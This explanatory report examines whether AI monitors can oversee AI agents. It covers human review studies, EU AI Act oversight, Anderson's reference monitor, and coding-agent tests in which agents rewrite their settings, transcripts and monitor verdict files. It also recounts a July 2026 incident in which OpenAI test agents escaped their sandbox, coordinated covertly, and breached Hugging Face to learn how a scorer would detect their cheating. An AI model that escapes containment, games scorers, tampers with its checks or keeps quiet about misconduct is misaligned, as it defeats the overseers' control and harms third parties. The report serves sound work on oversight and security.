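# Monitoring AI agents with other AI agents: what the monitors need in order to be trusted

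## The argument for monitoring AI agents with other agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do office work such as accounting. Some writers and software vendors argue that people cannot keep track of what these agents do, and that other AI agents must therefore watch them. A monitoring agent, or monitor, watches other agents and flags, blocks or stops their actions. Vendors also call it a "guardian agent" or "sentinel agent".

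An agent that handles a company's invoices might open each invoice that arrives by email, find the matching purchase order, enter the amount in the accounting system and schedule a payment at the bank. The software around the model, called the harness, connects the model to the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank, and carries out the actions the model chooses. It gets into those systems with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove who a program is or what it may do. A thief who copies the bank token can make payments in the agent's name, because the bank checks only the token. The harness can also write a log, a record of what the agent read and did, which an auditor can later use to work out why a payment went to a particular account.

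### The steps of the argument

The case for monitoring agents runs as follows:

1. Agents act faster than people can read.
2. Much of what they do leaves nothing for a person to see.
3. The number of agents grows faster than the staff who could watch them.
4. So software must do the watching.
5. The watching takes judgement, which fixed rules lack, so the watcher must itself be an AI agent.

Speed, visibility and numbers are facts that people can measure. The need for automated monitoring is inferred from those facts. The further inference that the monitor needs to be an agent depends on a claim about judgement.

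The evidence on speed is fairly good. An agent that must wait for approval can work only as fast as its reviewer, but many agents no longer wait. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions, many with its coding agent, Claude Code. Top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users tended to stop approving each step, but they interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, so they had not stopped watching altogether.

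A harness can log everything an agent does, but the record may still be useless to the person who has to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks permission to run a setup script. The command is one short, routine line, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, a payment by an invoice agent looks the same on screen whether the account number came from the supplier's file or from a forged email. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) relied on logs, lists of changes and traces of the model's reasoning, but the study concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

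Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. That figure covers only one field, and there is no comparable figure for the people available to review the agents. It is plausible that agents are increasing faster than those reviewers, but this has not been measured.

The facts behind this argument are better supported than the conclusions drawn from them. A company whose invoice agent works faster than its clerks can check could automate the monitoring, but it could also slow the agent down, let it draft payments without sending them, or have a clerk check only the large ones. If it does automate, a simple rule that holds every payment above a set amount needs no model. That rule will miss a payment of ordinary size to the wrong account, and catching that may take something like judgement. It is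 still unclear whether the monitor would then have to be an agent, or whether a model that only answers "allow" or "block" would be enough.

### Who makes the argument

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Visibility into AI Agents*, an academic paper on governance. They worried that an agent could take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone noticed. They assessed three measures: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The company that runs an agent already sees its inputs and outputs, so it can check them in real time, flag problems and intervene. It might pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. In the paper, they expect such monitoring to be automated because agents act quickly and at scale, while Chan's blog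 summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, leaves room for oversight "whether by humans or software".

Chan and colleagues point out that a real-time monitor can catch only what it can recognise in real time, so it is suited to breaches of clear rules, such as exceeding a spending cap or leaking sensitive data. Detecting harm that builds slowly, or that appears only when many agents act together, requires logs and comparison across agents. Chan and colleagues also warn that a record of what an agent does is nearly a record of what its user does, which governments or companies could abuse for surveillance. They do not claim that the monitor has to be an agent.

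Gartner, a research and advisory firm, does take that last step. In a June 2025 press release, *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030*, its analyst Avivah Litan said that as agents communicate with one another at great speed, "humans cannot keep up with the potential for errors and malicious activities". The release sorts guardian agents into reviewers, which check AI-generated content; monitors, which track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions while the agents run. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* describes three phases. In the first, quality control, guardians make sure that a system's outputs are as accurate as expected. In the observation phase they follow and explain how the system works, and in the protection phase they detect "rogue AI" and shut it down before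 it does harm.

Gartner has a commercial interest here. It sells research and advice to the executives the release is aimed at, and the release promotes a client report on guardian agents and the firm's security conferences. The release doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at its market forecast. It does include a poll of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders from May 2025, in which 24% had deployed a few agents and another 4% had deployed more than a dozen, so widespread use of agents was still mostly a prediction. Another Gartner analyst, Daryl Plummer, was more measured in Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*. He repeated that there are too few humans to oversee everything AI does, but wrote that guardian agents "aren't a silver bullet" and belong inside a wider set of controls. He also described a modest use for them, checking machine translations before readers see them.

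Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that does not yet exist in mature form. They say the need for it is growing, because the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Logging every model call and tool use would be too expensive to be practical, and the data would still be scattered among firms that do not share it.

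Srikumar and Nguyen accept that AI will flag problems at scale more effectively than people can, though it requires computing and engineering resources. Anthropic's real-time filters for harmful model outputs at one point added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. The company cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. But people still have to review what the filters flag, and Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. Automated monitoring can therefore shift the human bottleneck to reviewing alerts rather than remove it. For the near term, they advise matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications is monitored heavily and one that summarises meetings lightly.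 They think confining agents matters too, but that it can't replace monitoring because it works only against failures that someone has predicted.

### How well people review what agents do

The argument would be much weaker if people reviewed agents well. Researchers and companies have measured human review in several ways since 2025, and people have mostly done poorly.

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An approval rate proves little by itself because, as Anthropic concedes, most requests are probably harmless and should be approved.

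The August post describes a controlled experiment that is more telling. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed level.

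Anthropic sells the product that this experiment favours, and the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than people are with their own projects. The automated check also had an easier task here than it sometimes has in practice. In the earlier post, Anthropic's engineers reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. They wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

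People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of those seven. With groups of 34 and 44 people, this small gap is weak evidence that screening does harm. But people in the second group had approved every overreaching action that went through, and having fewer questions to answer had not made them more careful.

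Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst. They set most rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the system referred to them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check finished work, rather than how they approve single actions. In the study, 36 participants completed small programming tasks with a coding agent, which on some tasks produced code with a hidden defect that still passed the tests provided. The instructions stated that passing those tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Seeing an obvious error seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when a task with an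 obvious error came immediately before, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

People readily approve agents' requests, but it is less certain why. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests the cause is habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information to decide (some reports had both problems). The information shown to reviewers clearly matters. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Yan's participants,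 who read plain descriptions of each action, also caught far more than Anthropic's testers, who read commands, though the two experiments are not exactly comparable because the dangers differed too.

The claim that humans cannot keep up is therefore too broad. People review badly when an agent asks for approval often and in terms that hide the consequences. They do better with fewer, clearer decisions, but they still approve a lot that they should stop. This is a good reason to add an automated check, but a weaker reason to remove the human reviewer.

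### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, so companies cannot remove people from the most sensitive uses. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

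Article 14 also requires the people in charge to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must have a stop button, or something similar, to halt the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

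Making people aware of automation bias may not help much. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues still missed most of the hidden defects after being warned that passing tests guaranteed nothing. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on the providers of AI systems and so not adequately addressing the design and context that cause the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they were to begin in August 2026 but were delayed by an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products. An agent that decides whether a person is creditworthy would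 probably fall within the first group, while one that only pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside both.

On a plain reading, a monitoring agent cannot meet the duty in Article 14 by itself, since the Act puts natural persons in charge of oversight. It can help make their oversight effective, for instance by picking out the few actions a person needs to see, but they then depend on the monitor for what they know.

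### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs reliable detection, a protected identity, resistance to alteration and the power to stop the agents it watches.

A monitor's recall is the share of real attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake. If the invoice agent's monitor has poor recall, it lets forged invoices through, and if it has many false positives, it sends a stream of alerts to the same clerks whose attention had already failed. They will probably learn to click through those alerts as well.

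The monitor also has its own credentials, which may give access to more than those of any agent it watches, because it has to read the activity of all of them. An attacker who steals these credentials can see what the monitor sees, and can impersonate it to tell an agent or a member of staff that a payment is in order. The agents' identities need protection too, or the monitor may attribute an outsider's actions to the invoice agent.

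Resistance to alteration covers the monitor's program, settings and records. If the invoice agent can edit the list of approved accounts that the monitor consults, the monitor will pass a fraudulent payment while working as designed. Engineers distinguish tamper-resistant systems, which are hard to alter or switch off, from tamper-evident ones, which do not prevent alteration but make it detectable afterwards.

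Finally, a monitor that can only raise an alarm depends on someone responding in time. To prevent harm, it needs control over the enforcement point, the place between an agent and its tools where each action is allowed or refused. Even that may not be enough. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, which must then be stopped too, and that halting an agent can be difficult when other processes depend on it.

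## The 1972 reference monitor and today's coding agents

Long before AI agents existed, computer engineers had to protect monitoring software from the programs it watched. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it asked a panel of specialists how to keep each user away from files above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's approach, which centres on a component called a reference monitor. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions before anyone can rely on it.

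The panel worried most about what Anderson called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs that take over the operating system from within. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, and everyone inside held the same clearance. Like a malicious user, a coding agent has legitimate access to a developer's files, and it writes and runs code. Text hidden in a web page or document can turn it against the developer, an attack known as prompt injection.

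### Anderson's three conditions

A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user running that program may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". In such a table, the invoice agent's row might have "read" under the list of approved suppliers and "pay" under the bank account. If the agent tried to change the supplier list, the monitor would block the change because the agent has no "write" entry for that list.

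The monitor must check every access. Anderson's example of a system that failed to do this is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call on the operating system to read a file or print a page, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. A user who could trick the operating system could therefore reach anything. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards.

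The monitor must also be tamper-proof. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* describes an attacker who replaces parts of the operating system or targets the file of authorised users and passwords that the system relies on.

Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many. The second volume states the condition more strictly, requiring that the mechanism be "capable of being proved to be correct". Ordinary testing does not achieve this. The Air Force already used "tiger teams" of experts to try to break into its systems, and every team known at the time of the study had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even if a team failed, this would not show that the system was secure, because the team might only have lacked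 skill.

Anderson wrote that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified every user, the equipment is physically secure and nobody has interfered with the communication lines. A reference monitor therefore cannot stop a thief who presents the invoice agent's genuine bank token.

### Crosbie and Spafford's detection agents

A reference monitor prevents forbidden actions, while an intrusion detection system watches a computer for signs of attack and alerts a person. *Defending a Computer System using Autonomous Agents* (Crosbie and Spafford, 1994), a Purdue University report, proposed building an intrusion detection system out of many small programs, which it called autonomous agents. (The cover gives that year, but Purdue's library record dates the report to March 1995.) Each agent would watch one narrow thing, such as login attempts or network connections. An agent that saw something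 odd would message the others, and when enough messages accumulated, the system would alert its operator. The agents contained no language model. Trial and selection would produce them, with a person showing them examples of hostile and harmless traffic and grading their responses.

Crosbie and Spafford wrote that a subverted defence is "worse than useless" because it gives a false sense of security. They thought their design would resist subversion because the agents on each machine would develop differently, so an attacker who understood one would not understand the rest. If some agents were compromised, the others would keep working. Language-model monitors may lose this advantage when they all run on the same model, since a message that misleads one could mislead them all.

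Crosbie and Spafford present this resilience as a benefit of their design. *An Architecture for Intrusion Detection using Autonomous Agents*, by Balasubramaniyan, Garcia Fernandez and colleagues, takes a list of desirable features from earlier work and gives resistance to subversion a more exact meaning. The system must be able to monitor itself and detect whether an attacker has modified it. The list also includes running continually with little human supervision, recovering the previous state after a crash and putting little load on the computer.

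This requires only a tamper-evident monitor, whereas Anderson wanted one that nobody could change. A monitor may also fail to detect its own modification, because an attacker who can rewrite the monitor may be able to rewrite the part that detects changes.

### When the monitor is a language model

A monitor built on a language model can meet the requirement to check every action as well as any other monitor, because this depends on where engineers put it. Tampering is harder to rule out. The company can keep the monitor's program and settings out of the agent's reach, but the model still has to read proposed actions written by the agent or by an attacker who controls it, and that text may persuade the model. A table of permissions doesn't have this weakness, because the wording of a request has no effect on what the table contains.

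A language model used as a monitor fails the verification requirement outright. It reaches its verdict through a calculation involving a vast number of learned values, and its input can be almost any text. Researchers can't test every input, and they don't know how to prove that the verdict will always be right. They can only measure performance on samples, as Anthropic did with its automated check. These measurements help a company decide whether to use the check, but like the tests run by Anderson's tiger teams, they can't rule out undiscovered failures, especially when an attacker can choose the next command carefully.

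*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) graded common defences for AI agents on Anderson's three conditions. Rules written into a model's instructions, such as "stay in this folder", failed all three. Defences outside the model could meet the conditions on tampering and complete checking. Where a defence's correctness depended on a model, the researchers gave it only partial credit for verifiability, though Anderson's wording does not allow partial credit.

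A company can still use a model's judgement if a simpler program has the final say. In the invoice example, a small fixed program would keep the bank token at the enforcement point, so the agent could not pay anyone without going through it. The program would refuse any payment to an account missing from the supplier list. If a payment passed that check, a model could examine it and object, and the program would then hold the payment for a clerk. The model could not approve a payment that the program had refused.

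Engineers would then need to verify only the fixed program to be sure that no money went to an unlisted account. If the model missed a fraud, the company would be no worse protected than with the rule alone, and if the model objected to an honest payment, a clerk would lose some time. This holds only if the model's approval alone can never release a payment that the rule forbids. The guarantee also does not cover a fraudulent invoice from a listed supplier, and someone still has to protect the list.

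### One request through a formal monitor

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a mathematical definition of a monitor simple enough to reason about in this way. It has a state, which is whatever the monitor remembers, and two functions:

- The decision function takes the state, the tool that the agent wants to use and the details of the request. It returns "allowed" or "denied", along with a new state.
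- The update function takes the state and something that has just happened, such as the agent reading an email, and returns a new state.

In Dongol's example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent can use an Inbox tool, which reads email, and a Fetch tool, which opens web addresses. It also looks up Alice's private account number. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to open a web address with the account number in it, which would send the number to the attacker. The monitor's state is the set of tools the agent may currently use.

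| Event | Monitor's response | Tools allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account number from a trusted source | No change | Inbox, Fetch |
| The agent asks to read the email | Inbox is in the set, so the monitor allows the request. The update function then removes Fetch, because untrusted text has arrived | Inbox |
| The model follows the hidden instruction and asks to open the attacker's address | Fetch is no longer in the set, so the decision function returns "denied" | Inbox |

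The attacker receives nothing. If the update function had left Fetch in the set, the monitor would have allowed the last request and the attacker would have learned the account number. The monitor removed Fetch because the email's source was untrusted. It did not check whether the email was malicious, and it did not have access to the email's content when it decided whether to allow the reading.

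Dongol calls this removal of tools a fence. Suppose the monitor removes every tool that a hidden instruction could use when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives the tools back. Dongol proves that the attacker then cannot learn anything from the contents or order of the agent's messages that the task would not have disclosed anyway. The proof, which Dongol checked with the proof software Isabelle/HOL, does not depend on how susceptible the model is to hidden instructions. It does assume that each instruction triggers a single request, that the model follows the instruction on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the agent can reach its tools only through the monitor.

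However, an agent sometimes needs the tool it has lost. If Alice wanted a reply to the email, blocking the sending tool would prevent it. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied everything would also pass the security test, so someone must check separately that the agent can still do its job.

Alice could instead approve the sending. If she approves the next use of the sending tool, a hidden instruction can make the agent use that approval to send her private data, and the monitor will then block her own reply. If she approves one exact message, the agent can send only that message, but an attacker who can see when each step happens may still learn whether the private data matches the reply she approved.

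The proof covers Dongol's agents, which follow a plan that a trusted component fixes before any untrusted text arrives. It does not extend to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, as coding agents generally do, because without a plan there is no clean version of the task to compare them with. The result therefore shows that engineers can verify a fixed monitor, but for a more restricted kind of agent than the ones developers normally use.

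### What researchers found in three coding agents

Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent now does the work of an operating system, because it manages files, starts programs, uses the network and saves its state between sessions. Their paper's title mentions "Ring 0", the processor's most privileged mode, normally reserved for the core of the operating system, because an agent acts with the user's full authority by default. They compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a close equivalent in agents, and 65 were missing altogether, most of them protections. For most of the 116, the researchers based their judgment on their reading of documentation and designs.

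They tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a sealed container with no internet access, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs a script issued requests in place of the model, to show what the harness would block regardless of what the model did. In others the model made its own choices, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They also varied the permission settings, from the default to a "bypass" mode that turns off the usual approval.

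Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, but the agent could also run system commands, which had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file with a command, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Anderson found the same fault in GCOS III. Codex CLI did better in its default mode, where the operating system confines the agent, and Claude Code asks the user by default.

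In all three products, a program could also read another program's secrets, such as its keys to online services, if both ran under the same user account. When the researchers asked the agents to read out such a secret, Codex CLI's agent did so in all five runs and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret every time, but this behavior came from the model, and the harness did not require it.

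All three agents could change their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a more restricted mode. Li and colleagues did not test whether the products would act on the changes. But a monitor that keeps its rules in such a file has the weakness Anderson described, since the program it watches can rewrite them.

Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own session transcripts in bypass mode. When resuming a saved session, all three products accepted a forged entry and passed it to the model as if the user had written it. An investigator may therefore be reading a transcript that the agent has edited, and a resumed agent may act on a forged entry. Li and colleagues call for a record kept outside the agent that programs can add to but not alter.

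Claude Code and Codex CLI each have a model-based monitor that approves or refuses the agent's actions. Li and colleagues replaced the model's answers with broken replies, errors or silence. In all ten combinations the product blocked the action, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Both monitors approved nearly all of the harmless actions they received. The one mistake was a refusal by Claude Code's monitor, which misclassified an action on a test file as irreversible destruction and returned a message that the agent could try another tool.

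The design of Codex CLI's monitor is more worrying than its behaviour in these tests. The monitor reads the agent's justification for each action and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not try to persuade either monitor to approve something harmful, so their results do not show how often that would work.

The findings have other limits. The tests covered one model and particular versions of the products, and the researchers have told the vendors about the problems, so some may already be fixed. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Several of the worst results came from bypass mode, in which the user has turned off the approval step. Even so, the scripted runs show that nothing in these versions of the software blocked the actions, which is what matters for Anderson's conditions.

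### Whether the monitor has to be an agent

Some security practitioners would rather not add a second AI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, prefers network logs and ordinary security tools. A network log records which addresses a computer contacted. The agent can edit its transcript, but it cannot edit a network log if separate equipment writes it. The log would show that the invoice agent had contacted the bank, but not whether the payment was correct.

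Nvidia's OpenShell uses fixed enforcement. It runs an agent in a confined environment and applies written rules, from outside the agent's program, on what the agent may access. Li and colleagues give this general kind of confinement full marks on all three of Anderson's conditions, which seems generous on verifiability. People can read the rules in advance, but a confined environment usually depends on an operating system much larger than the one Anderson judged too big to verify.

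The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that uses AI but is not an agent. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate the probability that an action causes harm. The system would block the action if the estimate were too high. This design removes the risk that the monitor itself does something harmful, but the estimate would still come from a learned model that nobody can verify exhaustively.

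Those who want judgement in the monitor reply that fixed rules miss harms that depend on context, a weakness that also shows up in tests. In Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and the agent also has access to a password reset code. A rule that allows the agent to answer such emails lets it send the calendar, as she intended, but also lets it send the reset code if a hidden instruction tells it to. Someone could write a further rule about which data may go out in meeting replies, but they would then have to do the same for every other task, which is Dongol's objection to such policies.

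In the 1990s, Crosbie and Spafford had a system that could match known attacks against patterns, but they wrote that departures from normal behaviour have no fixed patterns to look for. They wanted something that could recognise patterns like a person and monitor constantly like a program. Their solution was a set of very small programs that could each do little except raise an alarm.

Judging context therefore takes more than a fixed rule, but it doesn't always require an agent. Suppose a listed supplier sends an invoice for goods that never arrived. Fixed software could collect the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record and give them to a model that answers only "allow" or "hold". An agent becomes useful when nobody can say beforehand which documents will matter, so the monitor has to read one before deciding where to look next. Such a monitor needs credentials for the company's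 systems and will read text that an attacker may have written. The same conditions made the invoice agent risky, and they are a good reason to let the monitor recommend a decision while a fixed program keeps control of the bank token.

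## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI had monitoring software, on-call staff and detailed records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

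Most of the evidence about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI also let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the evidence on those points comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

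### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI uses the test to measure how good a model is at hacking, so it switches off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. The agents could all install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

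About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves were among those 198. An agent that could not solve its task tended to look for a way to cheat.

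Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and it pointed to a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had got by cheating, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main motive and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. (An AI model did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.)

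The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that OpenAI had not set up.

### From the first messages to the restart

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning part of Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

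On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw the agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

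The agents' activity continued for another week, and late on 4 July it overloaded Artifactory and took the store down. An alert on 5 July brought the responders back, and this time they found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised programs inside the store, evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, with the route to administrator rights closed. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response did not know about it or grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

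### The intrusion and its discovery

Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential information, including more credentials. At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its own command on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face machines.

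They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site. It shut them out on 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

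Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The cause was a separate set of attacks, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating them on 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

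### How much speed mattered

According to passages from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, there were about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. No one could have carefully approved each action at that rate.

But speed does not explain why OpenAI took so long to find out. The agents were on the internet for three days before they first got into Hugging Face's servers, and anyone who had looked at the message board on 8 or 9 July would have had time to stop them. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first breach. Its report mentions no alert between the restart on 7 July and the one on 19 July. Nobody was looking during that period, and apparently no software alerted anyone.

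Speed mattered much more on 19 July, when people did respond within hours:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's central store |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of the machine that their container runs on |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
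| 00:55 next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

The security team took five and a half hours to get from an ambiguous alert to a shutdown. That is not an unusual pace, but it was too slow to protect the secrets, which the agents reached in under three hours. The incident supports the first step of the argument for monitoring agents, provided that the automated system can stop a run as well as report it.

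### How much people could have seen

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents using the new message board up to 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Agents set up mailboxes, claimed tasks and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

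The agents in this incident left a great deal for a person to see, although the argument's second step is that much of what agents do leaves nothing to see. OpenAI kept transcripts of their actions and of their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. Many agents wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A person who read the right part of the right transcript would have had little doubt that something was wrong.

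That transcript was hard to find. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and many ran for days. Most of the 1,300 or so transcripts that the investigators examined were very long, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the messages were full of abbreviations and agents' nicknames. No human team could have read everything as it arrived, so software had to do at least the first reading. This part of the case supports the third and fourth steps of the argument.

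A search of the transcripts found no agent that told a person about the cheating or hacking, though three to six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few agents showed restraint. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another used the message board, which no person was reading, to veto a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. It considered the email social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

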